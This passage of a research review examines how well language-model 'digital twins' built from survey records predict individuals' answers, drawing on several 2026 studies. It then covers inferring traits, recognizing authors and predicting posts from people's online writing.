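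Peng and colleagues' explanation is that the full record can help a twin put people in the right order without getting the level right, like the second model in the earlier three-person example. But accuracy would not have risen much even with the right level. From Cronbach's formula for squared error, predictions with the right average and the best possible spread have a mean squared error of

$$s^2(1 - r^2)$$

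where $s$ is the standard deviation of people's answers and $r$ the correlation across people. Raising $r$ from 0.105 to 0.555 reduces this from $0.99s^2$ to $0.69s^2$. The typical error is roughly the square root, so it falls by about a sixth. In the study, the average error fell from 10.8% of the scale to 9.3%, or about a seventh. The record therefore improved the predictions about as much as one could expect from the correlation. The improvement looks tiny because most people's answers were already close to what the demographic model predicted.

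Across all 164 outcomes, the correlation rose much less, from 0.145 to 0.197. By the same formula, that can reduce the squared error by less than 2%. Such a small improvement in ranking could help a county send bus timetables to the residents most likely to use them, but it would be of almost no use for predicting whether Maria will agree with a policy.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five distortions. They had not preregistered hypotheses about these, so this part of the study is exploratory.

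Peng and colleagues call the first "insufficient individuation". The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers the model gave with no information about the person (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's real answers (0.252). Peng and colleagues think a good twin should be closer to the person. That standard is demanding, because participants' second answers in Twin-2K-500 were themselves on average 0.183 of the scale away from their first, and even good predictions of individuals vary somewhat less than people's real answers.

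The second distortion is stereotyping, which Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes as answering like an average woman instead of a particular one. The full-record twins' answers differed by only 0.132 of the scale from the answers the model gave when it had only demographics. That could mean the model relied too much on demographics, but it would also happen if the rest of the record had little to do with the new questions. A study on hidden fees gives more direct evidence. Conservative participants supported price regulation less than liberal ones did, and the twins reproduced this difference but exaggerated the liberals' support.

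The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and more accurate for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias and suspect that the model's training data contain less text from some groups. It could also be that people with strong views choose the ends of the scale more often, where a prediction near the middle misses by more, or that some groups answer less consistently. We can't tell these explanations apart without a retest.

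The twins' average answers also showed ideological biases. The twins were more likely than the participants to answer that people are fair and can be trusted. Their answers also indicated more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and they rated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. A company that tested a hiring algorithm on these twins would therefore underestimate how many applicants would object to it.

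The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins showed far more knowledge of fees and surcharges than the participants, and more often chose answers that reflect good quantitative reasoning. The participants showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes that option more popular, but the twins did not. Peng and colleagues also count the twins' lack of a compromise effect, a preference for the middle option, as hyper-rational, but the participants did not show that effect either.

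In some experiments, the twins' answers matched the published literature better than they matched the people the twins were supposed to represent, which hyper-rationality does not explain. In one study, the researchers reminded people to think about accuracy before deciding whether to share news headlines. Earlier research had suggested that this would make people share fewer false ones. The twins did share fewer, but the participants showed no reliable change. The twins also showed the default effect only in the classic experiment, on organ donation, while the participants showed it only in the newer one, on green energy.

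Such distortions would be less of a problem if researchers could anticipate them. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both participants and twins. The actual effect fell within the range of uncertainty around the experts' average prediction in all five experiments for the participants, but in only two for the twins.

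### How many people's answers is a twin worth?

The mega-study's results look better compared with those of a classifier, which has to be trained on other people's answers to the same question. For each of the 106 outcomes with more than 650 participants, Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on the full records and some participants' answers to the new question, then had it predict everyone else's answers.

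The classifier needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation across people, and from about 225 when the classifier and the twins both had only demographic facts. So a researcher who already has people's records could use twins to rank them on a new question about as well as by surveying 180 of them and training the classifier on their answers. The classifier needed only about 75 participants' answers to match the twins' accuracy.

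The classifier's correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it learned from 650 people's answers. Peng and colleagues conclude that the records contain only limited information about how people would answer these questions. The twins' correlation of 0.2 is low, but it is a fair part of what a standard method could get from the same records. The classifier had to learn which of hundreds of answers mattered, so it might have done better with thousands of participants. Peng and colleagues released their data, which later allowed Ahn and colleagues to examine in more detail what the twins had missed.

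Twins can stand in for far fewer people when the aim is to estimate the average answer. Their averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of ten randomly chosen people would be about as far off. To learn what the public thinks of a new bus line, for example, asking a few dozen people would work better than running any number of these twins.

### Twins from an existing panel

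Most twin studies use data that researchers collected to build twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, instead used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed people in Germany since 1984. They built twins of 500 participants in the 2023 wave and predicted their answers to 183 held-out questions. Each persona contained either 38 basic facts about the person or those facts plus up to 728 other answers. The panel's license rules out commercial models that run on outside servers, so they ran three smaller models on their own hardware.

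Here the longer record clearly helped. One model, Qwen 3, had an accuracy of about 0.65 with no information about the person, 0.71 with the basic facts and 0.76 with the full record. Its correlation across people rose from 0 to 0.27 and then to 0.50. Averaged over all models and prompt formats, using the full record instead of the basic facts raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and the correlation by 0.22. The best accuracy was 0.788, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation in the mega-study.

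As in the mega-study, more information improved ranking more than accuracy. The first 182 answers that Kinzinger and Hartmann added to the basic facts did not raise average accuracy, although the correlation rose slightly. Most of the improvement came from the next 364, and the last 182 added little. They started with the questions on which people differed most, but adding questions in random order worked just as well. The full record raised Qwen 3's accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of questions where it was least accurate without a persona, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest third, where it was already right about 90% of the time.

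With the full record, all three models were up to 10 points more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a written summary, though the original text was almost three times as long. The summaries lost detail. For example, one woman had chosen the lowest of six points for how much she gets annoyed when others take her attention away, but the summary said only that she does not react annoyed. Peng and colleagues, however, found that a summary worked about as well as the full record, perhaps because their summaries kept test scores as numbers.

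Not all of the five distortions recurred. Qwen 3's answers varied almost exactly as much as people's, and the answers of Mistral's Ministral 3 varied slightly more. Only Google's Gemma 4 gave answers that varied less. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test for ideological bias.

They suggest that the twins did better because the German panel contains more information that distinguishes individuals than the personality and cognitive tests in Twin-2K-500. That may be true, but the two sets of twins also predicted very different kinds of questions. The researchers using the German panel chose the held-out questions at random from the same survey that supplied the record. About two thirds of the 183 questions concerned work, income and taxes, housing and household equipment, or migration, and only seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Although the researchers removed near-duplicates,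 facts about a person's circumstances are closely connected. Someone's job and working hours, for instance, reveal a lot about their income. The twins in the mega-study, by contrast, had to predict reactions to articles, products and policies that were not in the record.

The German results show that a long record of a person's answers can be much more useful than a demographic profile when the missing answers are closely related to the recorded ones. A firm could use twins built from such records to fill gaps in its customer data. The mega-study is better evidence of how well twins would predict those customers' reactions to a product they have never seen, and in that study the long record was hardly more useful than the 14 demographic facts.

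## What do models miss about a person, and would more data or better models supply it?

The twins in the mega-study were given hundreds of answers from each person, but their predictions only weakly matched how people ranked relative to one another. People's departures from the average answer may be mostly chance, which no model could predict, or they may be lasting differences that the twins fail to capture. Ahn and colleagues could check this because the participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice. They also analyzed data from the mega-study, from a US election survey and from SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments.

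### Splitting an answer three times

Suppose Maria rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly she supports more county spending on buses, parks and schools. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Buses | Parks | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's answer | 45 | 65 | 80 |
| Item mean | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Deviation | −15 | +15 | +10 |
| Noise | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Stable signal | −20 | +20 | +15 |
| General tendency | +5 | +5 | +5 |
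| Question-specific signal | −25 | +15 | +10 |

The item mean for buses is 60, so Maria's answer of 45 is a deviation of −15. On the day of the survey she happened to answer 5 points higher than she usually would. That is noise, and without it her deviation would have been −20, which is her stable signal. Averaged over the three questions, her stable signal is +5, so she tends to give slightly higher answers than other people do. Compared with this general tendency, her answer on buses is 25 points lower, and this last part is her question-specific signal. In symbols,

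$$z_{pi} = \bar{z}_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is the item mean, $\theta_p$ the person's general tendency, $\gamma_{pi}$ the question-specific signal and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ the noise.

Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers to 49 questions with ordered options to estimate the sources of variance in deviations. Noise made up 38.8% of the variance and stable signal 61.2%. The stable signal consisted of 6.4 points of general tendency and 54.8 points that were question-specific. So most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's is lasting and specific to particular questions.

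Question-specific answers can still reflect an outlook that many people share. A conservative might give low answers on welfare and high ones on border security. These average out to a general tendency close to zero, so the whole pattern counts as question-specific even though it follows from a broad political outlook. In the mega-study, a model given only demographic facts recovered some question-specific signal but no general tendency.

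### How much of this the models recover

In all four datasets, the models explained little of people's deviations, and predicting the item mean for everybody was more accurate.

| Dataset | Model | De-meaned R² | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| US election survey | GPT-3 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
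| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The datasets define accuracy differently, so scores can be compared only within a row. The election survey's higher score comes from only four questions, and mostly from two of them. GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variation in how liberal or conservative people called themselves and 19% of the variation in party identification, but almost none in patriotism.

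A perfect predictor could explain 61.2%, so the 5.3% in Twin-2K-500 is about 9% of the maximum. Ahn and colleagues also measured how much of each part of the stable signal the twins recovered, and compared this with the participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins had not seen. The earlier answers, though noisy, recovered 58% of the question-specific signal, compared with about 10% for the twins. For people's general tendency, the earlier answers recovered 88% and the twins 32%.

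The twins' success depended heavily on the kind of question. In one Twin-2K-500 task, people rate their support for ten policies and then estimate the share of the public that supports each one. The other 29 questions come mostly from experiments on judgment. The next table gives the question-specific signal in each set, in percentage points of the variance in deviations.

| Questions | Present in people's answers | Recovered from earlier answer | Recovered by twin |
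|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| 29 other questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recovered about a quarter of the signal on people's own policy views. On the 29 other questions they recovered less than 1%, although people's responses to those were also fairly stable. This is probably because the personas include a person's party and religion, which are informative about policy views but help little in predicting how someone will react to a puzzle about probabilities. Twins don't always do better on political questions, though. The mega-study's twins ranked people less accurately on those questions than they did on average.

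### Longer and better organized records

A richer persona helps. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² was 0.1% with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. But the 14 demographic facts recovered 3.1 points of question-specific signal, and hundreds of further answers raised this only to 4.3. Participants in the mega-study answered each question once, so Ahn and colleagues had to use the noise level from Twin-2K-500 to estimate how much signal there was. By that estimate, the full record recovered 9% of the signal.

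The topic of the added information matters more than its length. The German panel's twins gained far more from a long record, and their held-out questions came from the same survey as the record. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) gave its twins each person's earlier ratings of smoking-cessation messages. These twins predicted ratings of further messages better than conventional machine learning or models without such a history did. They also used more of the rating scale.

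*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings. Hwang and colleagues found that the three past opinions closest in meaning to a new question were as useful as a person's demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant detail to the persona, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by up to 30 points on tasks with objectively correct answers.

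If relevance matters this much, researchers might improve a twin by reorganizing the record it already has. Two 2026 studies from the University of Chicago tried this with Twin-2K-500. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite each of 100 people's records as a profile in three parts. "Background" covered who the person is and what they believe, "decision procedure" covered how they reason, and "evaluation" covered what they value, including their budget and tastes. Using the profile instead of the raw record raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with the small model GPT-5.4 nano and by 1.2 points with the somewhat larger GPT-5.4 mini.

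Most of the gain came from the part on what people value. Adding it to the other two raised accuracy on the pricing questions, which ask whether someone would buy a product at a given price, by 3.4 points with nano and 2.6 with mini. Letting the model draw bolder inferences about the person made no detectable difference. The pricing questions make up a third of the items, and when Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, the overall gain remained statistically significant only for GPT-5.4 mini.

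In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) worked only on the pricing questions. Their procedure uses a language model to propose traits that might affect purchases, looks for evidence of each trait in a person's record, and keeps a trait only if adding that evidence makes predictions more accurate. They ran it on 20 people's decisions about 20 products. It kept two of six proposed traits, spending restraint and a liking for distinctive brands, and the evidence for both came from just seven survey questions. It also produced a written rule for when each trait should matter.

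They then tested the result on 30 other people and 20 other products. GPT-5.4 nano predicted 57.3% of the decisions correctly with the full record and 62.3% with the seven answers and the rule. When the predictions were scored against the answers the same people gave in a later survey, the figures were 55.8% and 62.6%. Larger models given the full record, including the full-size GPT-5.4, did not reliably outperform nano with the same record, let alone nano with the rule.

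The full record contained the same seven answers, so nano must have been using them poorly. But the rule came from other people's purchase decisions, so some of the gain may reflect a better estimate of how readily people buy things in general. Participants gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases, and even the improved twin scored more than 20 points below that.

### Newer models

GPT-4.1 had the highest de-meaned R² of any model in the mega-study when its randomness was set to zero. With the full record, GPT-5 scored 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8% and DeepSeek 3.4%. At its default randomness, GPT-4.1 scored only 3.1%, so this setting mattered about as much as the choice of model.

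Wang and colleagues compared older and newer models as digital twins, using questions from a study by Moore-Berg and colleagues. That study asked Democrats and Republicans in 2020 how warmly they felt toward each party and how "evolved and civilized" they considered its members, and then how they thought the other side would answer. Each party overestimated the other's hostility, by 24 to 38 points on the four measures. The twins had to predict these answers, a task that should suit them because a person's party is directly relevant to the answers.

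| Older and newer model | Average error in the four gaps | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 | 44.8, 23.3 | 0.190, 0.222 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0, 15.8 | 0.195, 0.187 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout | 80.4, 69.4 | 0.017, 0.111 |

In every pair, the newer model was better at predicting the average gaps. GPT's error nearly halved, but its ability to tell people of the same party apart improved only slightly, and Qwen's did not improve. GPT-5.4 was the best model at telling people apart, while Qwen3.8 was the best at predicting the averages. These comparisons involve few models, and the models in each pair differ in more than their age, but they suggest that a model can get much better at describing the public without getting much better at describing a particular person.

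### Learning from other people's answers

Fine-tuning a model on people's answers can make its twins differ from one another almost as much as people do, but mostly not in the ways that the actual people differ. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their original versions. One was a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had trained for the mega-study on the participants' earlier answers in Twin-2K-500. Before fine-tuning, the twins' answers to a typical question varied 63% as much as people's did, and afterwards 93% as much. But the question-specific signal the model recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7.

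The fine-tuned model also got worse at predicting averages. Its average answers were 20 points from the item means, compared with 9 before fine-tuning. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 0.5 points of question-specific signal, down from 5.7.

The model that did far better on the experiments in its training than on held-out ones was fine-tuned on SocSci210. On the held-out experiments, it explained less of people's deviations than GPT-4o-mini, which explained 1.8% without that training. A variant trained by a different method, shown in the table of four datasets above, only matched GPT-4o-mini. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite the developers' finding that, in unseen experiments, the distribution of simulated answers after fine-tuning was closer to people's than GPT-4o's was. That can be true even if the model is no better at predicting which person gives which answer.

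Park and colleagues got the opposite result. Fine-tuning raised their model's accuracy on survey questions from 69.0% to 75.2%. One likely reason is that they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, whereas Peng and colleagues trained theirs on different questions. Learning that people who complain about traffic tend to want more spending on transport helps a model predict answers about transport spending, but it may be useless or misleading for other questions.

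This probably isn't the whole explanation. Toubia and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on what Ahn and colleagues describe as "500 labeled personas", which suggests that its training also included answers to the target questions, and the model still recovered less. But their fine-tuning was light, and their target questions came largely from experiments on judgment. A person's record may contain little that helps predict answers to such questions. Park and colleagues' survey questions were about politics, religion, family and work, which their participants had discussed at length. When the same researchers fine-tuned a model to predict choices in economic games, the model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

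The studies also scored their models differently. Park and colleagues used exact agreement, which, unlike de-meaned R², rises when a model learns the most common answer to each question. But a model they fine-tuned on demographic facts alone could learn those answers just as well, and it reached only 62.2% agreement, about three points more than always guessing the most common answer would score. Most of the better model's lead must therefore have come from the interviews and surveys.

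Ahn and colleagues also tried a much simpler way of learning from other people's answers. For each question, they used people's records to predict their deviations with ridge regression, a standard statistical method for combining many weak predictors. They trained it on some participants and tested it on others. It explained 9.0% of deviations in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. Like the mega-study's classifier, the regression had the advantage of other people's answers, but its better results show that the records contain considerably more about these people than the twins' predictions reflect.

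### Why the twins miss so much

The simplest explanation is that the models lack information. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that no set of inputs fully captures a person. Fröhling and colleagues cite work by Hu and Collier in which the facts in a typical persona explained less than 10% of the differences in how people judged texts. In Twin-2K-500, even the regression left about three quarters of the stable signal unexplained. Some of that may depend on combinations of answers that a regression can't pick up from 2,000 people. But much of it is probably missing from the record, because nobody asked Maria anything that bears on her reaction to a particular puzzle or product.

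Models also fail to use information they have, as the regression's lead and the pricing rule both suggest. But in both cases, the researchers needed other people's answers to find out which parts of the record mattered. For a new question, a model has to work this out from its general knowledge, and it may guess wrong.

Suchecki and Florès examined how models use a persona. In their European survey data, a person's listed attributes explained 19% of the variance in real answers. In the synthetic answers, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Personal values accounted for most of this variation in both models, but for only about a third of the explained variance in real people's answers. When they removed the three most influential attributes from the prompt, the models relied on a few of the others instead.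 They liken the models to a judge who applies a few cues more consistently than real respondents do. For example, a simulated person who values security always answers like a typical security-minded person, while the real person often does not.

Post-training is a third possible cause of narrow answers, because it rewards a chatbot for giving the one best answer. Suchecki and Florès cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback makes a model's output less varied. Fröhling and colleagues describe a comparison by Hu and colleagues in which post-trained models did best on questions where most people agree, and base models did best where opinions vary widely. Suchecki and Florès caution that none of this proves post-training narrowed the answers of the models they tested.

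Making the answers more varied would not solve the problem of predicting individuals. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave answers almost as varied as people's but predicted individuals worse. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't help much either. In the European data, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the persona left unexplained, and because it was random, it could not show how Maria differs from other people like her. Post-training may explain much of the variance compression, but the missing and unused information matters more for predicting individuals.

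A model without the relevant information tends to predict what people in general would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this outside opinion surveys too, when models filled in personality questionnaires for people using texts those people had written. In many of its tests, the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default answers, so their average error was low even though they showed little about the individual. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

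### How much human measurement can twins replace?

A researcher may only want to survey fewer people, without caring about Maria in particular. Wang and colleagues call twins "statistically substitutable" if combining them with fewer human answers can estimate the quantity of interest as precisely as the full human study, without introducing bias. Whether twins are substitutable depends on what the researcher wants to estimate, so the same twins can qualify in one study and not in another.

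The usual method is to survey $n$ people and to obtain twins' predictions both for them and for $N$ others. If $Y$ stands for people's answers and $\hat{Y}$ for the twins', the estimate of the average answer is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda \hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(Y_j - \lambda \hat{Y}_j\right)$$

The first term is the twins' average for the people nobody surveyed, and the second corrects it using the people who did answer. If every twin's answer is 10 points too high, the error raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the twins' answers count. At 0, the estimate is the average of the human answers.

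Wrong averages therefore do no harm, but twins that can't tell people apart are of no use. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls by at most

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between twins and people. A correlation of 0.2, like the mega-study's, could save at most 4% of the human answers, even with an unlimited number of twins. To make up for a missing tenth of the sample, $\rho^2$ must exceed 0.1, which requires a correlation of about 0.32.

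Wang and colleagues applied this to twelve experiments in Twin-2K-500, each comparing two groups that saw different versions of a question. The twins had to predict who would answer higher than others in the same group. The median correlation between their predictions and people's answers was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26. The researchers then simulated studies that had reached only 90% of their planned sample, 500 times for each experiment, and the twins never made up for the missing participants. When the planned study was much smaller, they sometimes did, but in at most 18% of attempts.

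One experiment tested whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, which many researchers would call a successful replication. But within groups, the correlation between people and their twins was only 0.003. The twins with the highest correlation showed an average effect in the wrong direction. In the study of Democrats and Republicans, the largest saving was 6.9%, and achieving it required already knowing the best weight. When researchers had to estimate the weight from a small sample, using the twins often made the results less precise.

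Twins could help more where they can rank people well. In the German panel, Qwen 3's correlation averaged 0.50, which by the same formula could reduce the number of human answers needed for a typical question by up to a quarter. A panel with long records on thousands of members could therefore put some new questions to only some of them, provided those questions are closely related to ones the members have already answered.

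## Can people be predicted from what they write online?

Building a twin from surveys requires people who are willing to answer hundreds of questions. Social media posts already exist in huge numbers, and collecting them doesn't require the writers' help. Suppose Maria posts in a few online forums under a pseudonym. Someone could use her posts to infer her age or personality, to identify her, or to predict what she will write next. These tasks need different information, so a model can do well at one and badly at another. If she mentions her night shifts and the name of her town, a reader may guess her job and perhaps identify her, but will still not know what she will post about a bus tax.

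### Inferring traits

The best-known early results used Facebook likes instead of text. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) predicted people's politics, personality and other attributes from the pages they had liked. Given one Democrat and one Republican, its model could tell which was which 85% of the time. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared such predictions with the judgments of people's Facebook friends. The computer's predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own personality scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments.

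Both studies trained their models on the likes and scores of many other people. Language models can make some inferences without such training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* that these models could infer attributes such as gender, location and relationship status from what people post online.

People often come close to stating such facts outright, but they rarely do so with their personality. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports how four models filled in a 60-question personality test for 125 Facebook users, based on about 870 words of posts per person. On openness, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the scores of a large reference population. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned something from the posts, because without them it was off by only 0.58, and two much smaller models,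 also without posts, were off by 0.47. Always guessing the average would also beat random draws. If scores follow a bell curve, its error is about 30% lower, which would be about 0.48 here if the users resembled the reference population.

GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness, but 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. More than half of the users scored above 4, so a model that rates everyone as open-minded will look accurate on average.

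The posts improved some predictions, such as GPT-4's for agreeableness, but giving the models more text did not reliably help. In another test, the researchers gave the models each person's actual personality scores instead of the posts. Most models still could not fill in the questionnaire in a way that reproduced those scores for people at both ends of the scale. GPT-4 could, though most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So the smaller models would probably have failed even if the posts had contained complete information about a person's personality. Newer models may be better both at inferring personality from posts and at filling in the questionnaire to match, since all four models were old when the study appeared in 2026.

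### Recognizing the author

Recognizing an author is a different problem, and language models have greatly improved the results. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them or to other accounts of the same person. In the best case, the method found the right match for 68% of accounts, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. At the same precision, the best method without a language model found almost none.

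The method relies largely on personal details that people mention in passing, such as their work and interests, and much less on writing style. Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab and colleagues that the models mostly do more cheaply what a skilled investigator could already do. Lermen and colleagues also warn that their test accounts were probably easier to match than most, because many belonged to people who had openly linked them to their real names before the researchers removed the links for the test. In a harder test with users of film forums, the method found only 2.8% of the matches when 99% of the matches it reported had to be correct.

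A detail can identify someone without revealing much else about them. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Knowing Maria's birthday makes her much easier to identify, but it doesn't help predict her opinion of the county's buses.

### Predicting the next word

To measure how well a model predicts someone's writing, researchers give it a text the person wrote and look up the probability $p$ it assigned to each token based on the text before it. The token's surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits. Entropy is the average surprise for an ideal predictor that uses the true probabilities, and a real model's average can't be lower in the long run. An entropy of $h$ bits per word means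 as much uncertainty as a choice among $2^h$ equally likely words, and $2^h$ is called the perplexity.

Different models cut text into tokens of different lengths, so a fair comparison divides the total surprise by the number of characters $C$:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i -\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1 \cdots t_{i-1})$$

If a model gives "bus" and the space before it a probability of one eighth, that makes 3 bits over four characters, or 0.75 bits per character.

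In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models*, Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) tested how well four language models could predict posts by 5,102 English-language users of Twitter (now X). The models predicted 250 posts by each user, given either no other text or up to 250 earlier posts. The earlier posts came from the user, from the 15 people the user mentioned most often, or from strangers. When they did not all fit into the prompt, the researchers dropped the oldest.

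Without any earlier posts, the models needed between 1.5 and 2 bits per character. All three kinds of posts reduced this, and in every model the user's own posts helped most, followed by friends' posts and then strangers'. The largest model, Llama-2 70B, needed 1.12 bits when it had the user's own posts. At that rate, a four-letter word and a space take 5.6 bits, which is like choosing among nearly 50 equally likely words. Conversation seems easier to predict. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) measured about 4 bits per word in recorded conversations, which corresponds to 16 equally likely words. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit each, because much of what people say is filler.

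Strangers' posts help because they show the model what a tweet looks like, including its usual length and the use of hashtags and mentions (other users' names after an @ sign). When Remeli and colleagues removed hashtags and mentions, the benefit of strangers' posts to Llama-2 shrank by about 20%, and that of the user's own posts by about 7%. They also fine-tuned two of the models on 10 million other tweets. The fine-tuned models predicted posts better without any context, and adding earlier posts to the prompt mostly gave little or no further improvement. Only Llama-3 8B still improved when given the user's own posts. Much of what the original models had gained from a person's history was therefore knowledge of how people write on Twitter.

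Some of it did concern the individual. Remeli and colleagues also took the fine-tuned version of GPT-2, the smallest model, and, for each user, trained a separate copy on each kind of post. The copies trained on the user's own posts again made the best predictions.

Remeli and colleagues conclude that online speech is surprisingly hard to predict, and that their findings don't support the worry that language models have made individual expression predictable. Most users' posts were harder for GPT-2 to predict than those of three financial news accounts. They also compare their results with an estimate of 1.12 bits per character for English in general. Only Llama-2 matched that estimate, and only when given the user's own posts.

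That estimate is a poor benchmark because the figure for English depends on how much text comes before. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that the bits per character in web text keep falling as the models are given more of a document, up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. The figure also varies by genre and is clearly higher for poetry. Comparing Llama-2's result with 1.12 bits therefore doesn't show whether the model had reached a limit or whether tweets are unusually unpredictable.

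The models are also old. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and today's much stronger models would probably need fewer bits, though it is hard to say how many. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on the best commercial models because it requires the probability of every token. Remeli and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4 because OpenAI gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step.

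### Can friends' posts replace a person's own?

Remeli and colleagues designed their study to test an earlier and more alarming result. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) estimated how much information Twitter posts contain about what a user will write next. They studied 927 users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. The posts of eight or nine of these contacts together held as much predictive information as the user's own past posts. They warned that someone who never joined the platform might still be profiled through friends who did.

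They did not predict any posts. They estimated the entropy directly from how often sequences of words recur, and got about 6.6 bits per word for a typical user. They then worked out how often an ideal predictor could guess the next word correctly, using a result called Fano's inequality:

$$h \le H(\Pi) + (1 - \Pi)\log_2(N - 1)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the share of correct guesses, $N$ is the number of words in the user's vocabulary, about 5,000, and $H(\Pi)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\Pi$. The highest $\Pi$ that satisfies this averaged about 53%.

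The 53% figure is the highest accuracy possible for any text with an entropy of about 6.6 bits per word. Reaching it would require one word at each step to be much likelier than the rest, and the rest to be equally unlikely. If a user instead chose each word from about 100 equally likely ones, the entropy would be about the same, but the best possible guess would be right only 1% of the time. Real writing lies somewhere between these two cases, so actual methods may not come near 53%.

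Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to a very large number of contacts and estimated an accuracy ceiling of 61% from friends' posts alone and 64% when the user's own posts were included. They therefore state that friends supply 95% of the achievable accuracy. But in their control tests, posts by strangers approached a ceiling of 51%, which is 80% of the achievable accuracy. Most of the information in friends' posts about Maria's next word is thus about how people write in English and what is in the news.

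Remeli and colleagues found the user's own posts more useful than friends' posts in all four models. Training the copies of GPT-2 on friends' posts as well as the user's own brought no clear improvement. The researchers think friends' posts are unlikely to be as useful as a person's own.

Their result doesn't refute the earlier one, which was a ceiling, because a better method might get more out of friends' posts. The two studies also used different amounts of text from friends. Bagrow and colleagues had over 2,000 posts per person on average, so eight or nine friends together supplied many times more text than the user did. Remeli and colleagues used the same number of posts from the user as from all the friends combined. When the number of posts is equal, Maria's own are the better guide to what she will write. A company with all her friends' posts could still learn something about her,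 but no one has yet shown with a model that those posts can replace her own.

### Predicting the next reply

Bits per character measure how well a model predicts exact wording. A model could correctly predict that Maria will object to the bus tax and still assign a low probability to the words she uses. For many purposes, predicting the substance of what she says would be enough.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, had models predict how a given user would reply to a particular post. They converted each prediction and the real reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the distance between the two. A distance of 0 indicates the same meaning, as far as this method can detect, and the maximum is 2. The table shows the results for 650 English-language users of X with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, before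 and after fine-tuning on other users' replies.

| Information about the user | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography written by another model | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Up to 29 earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

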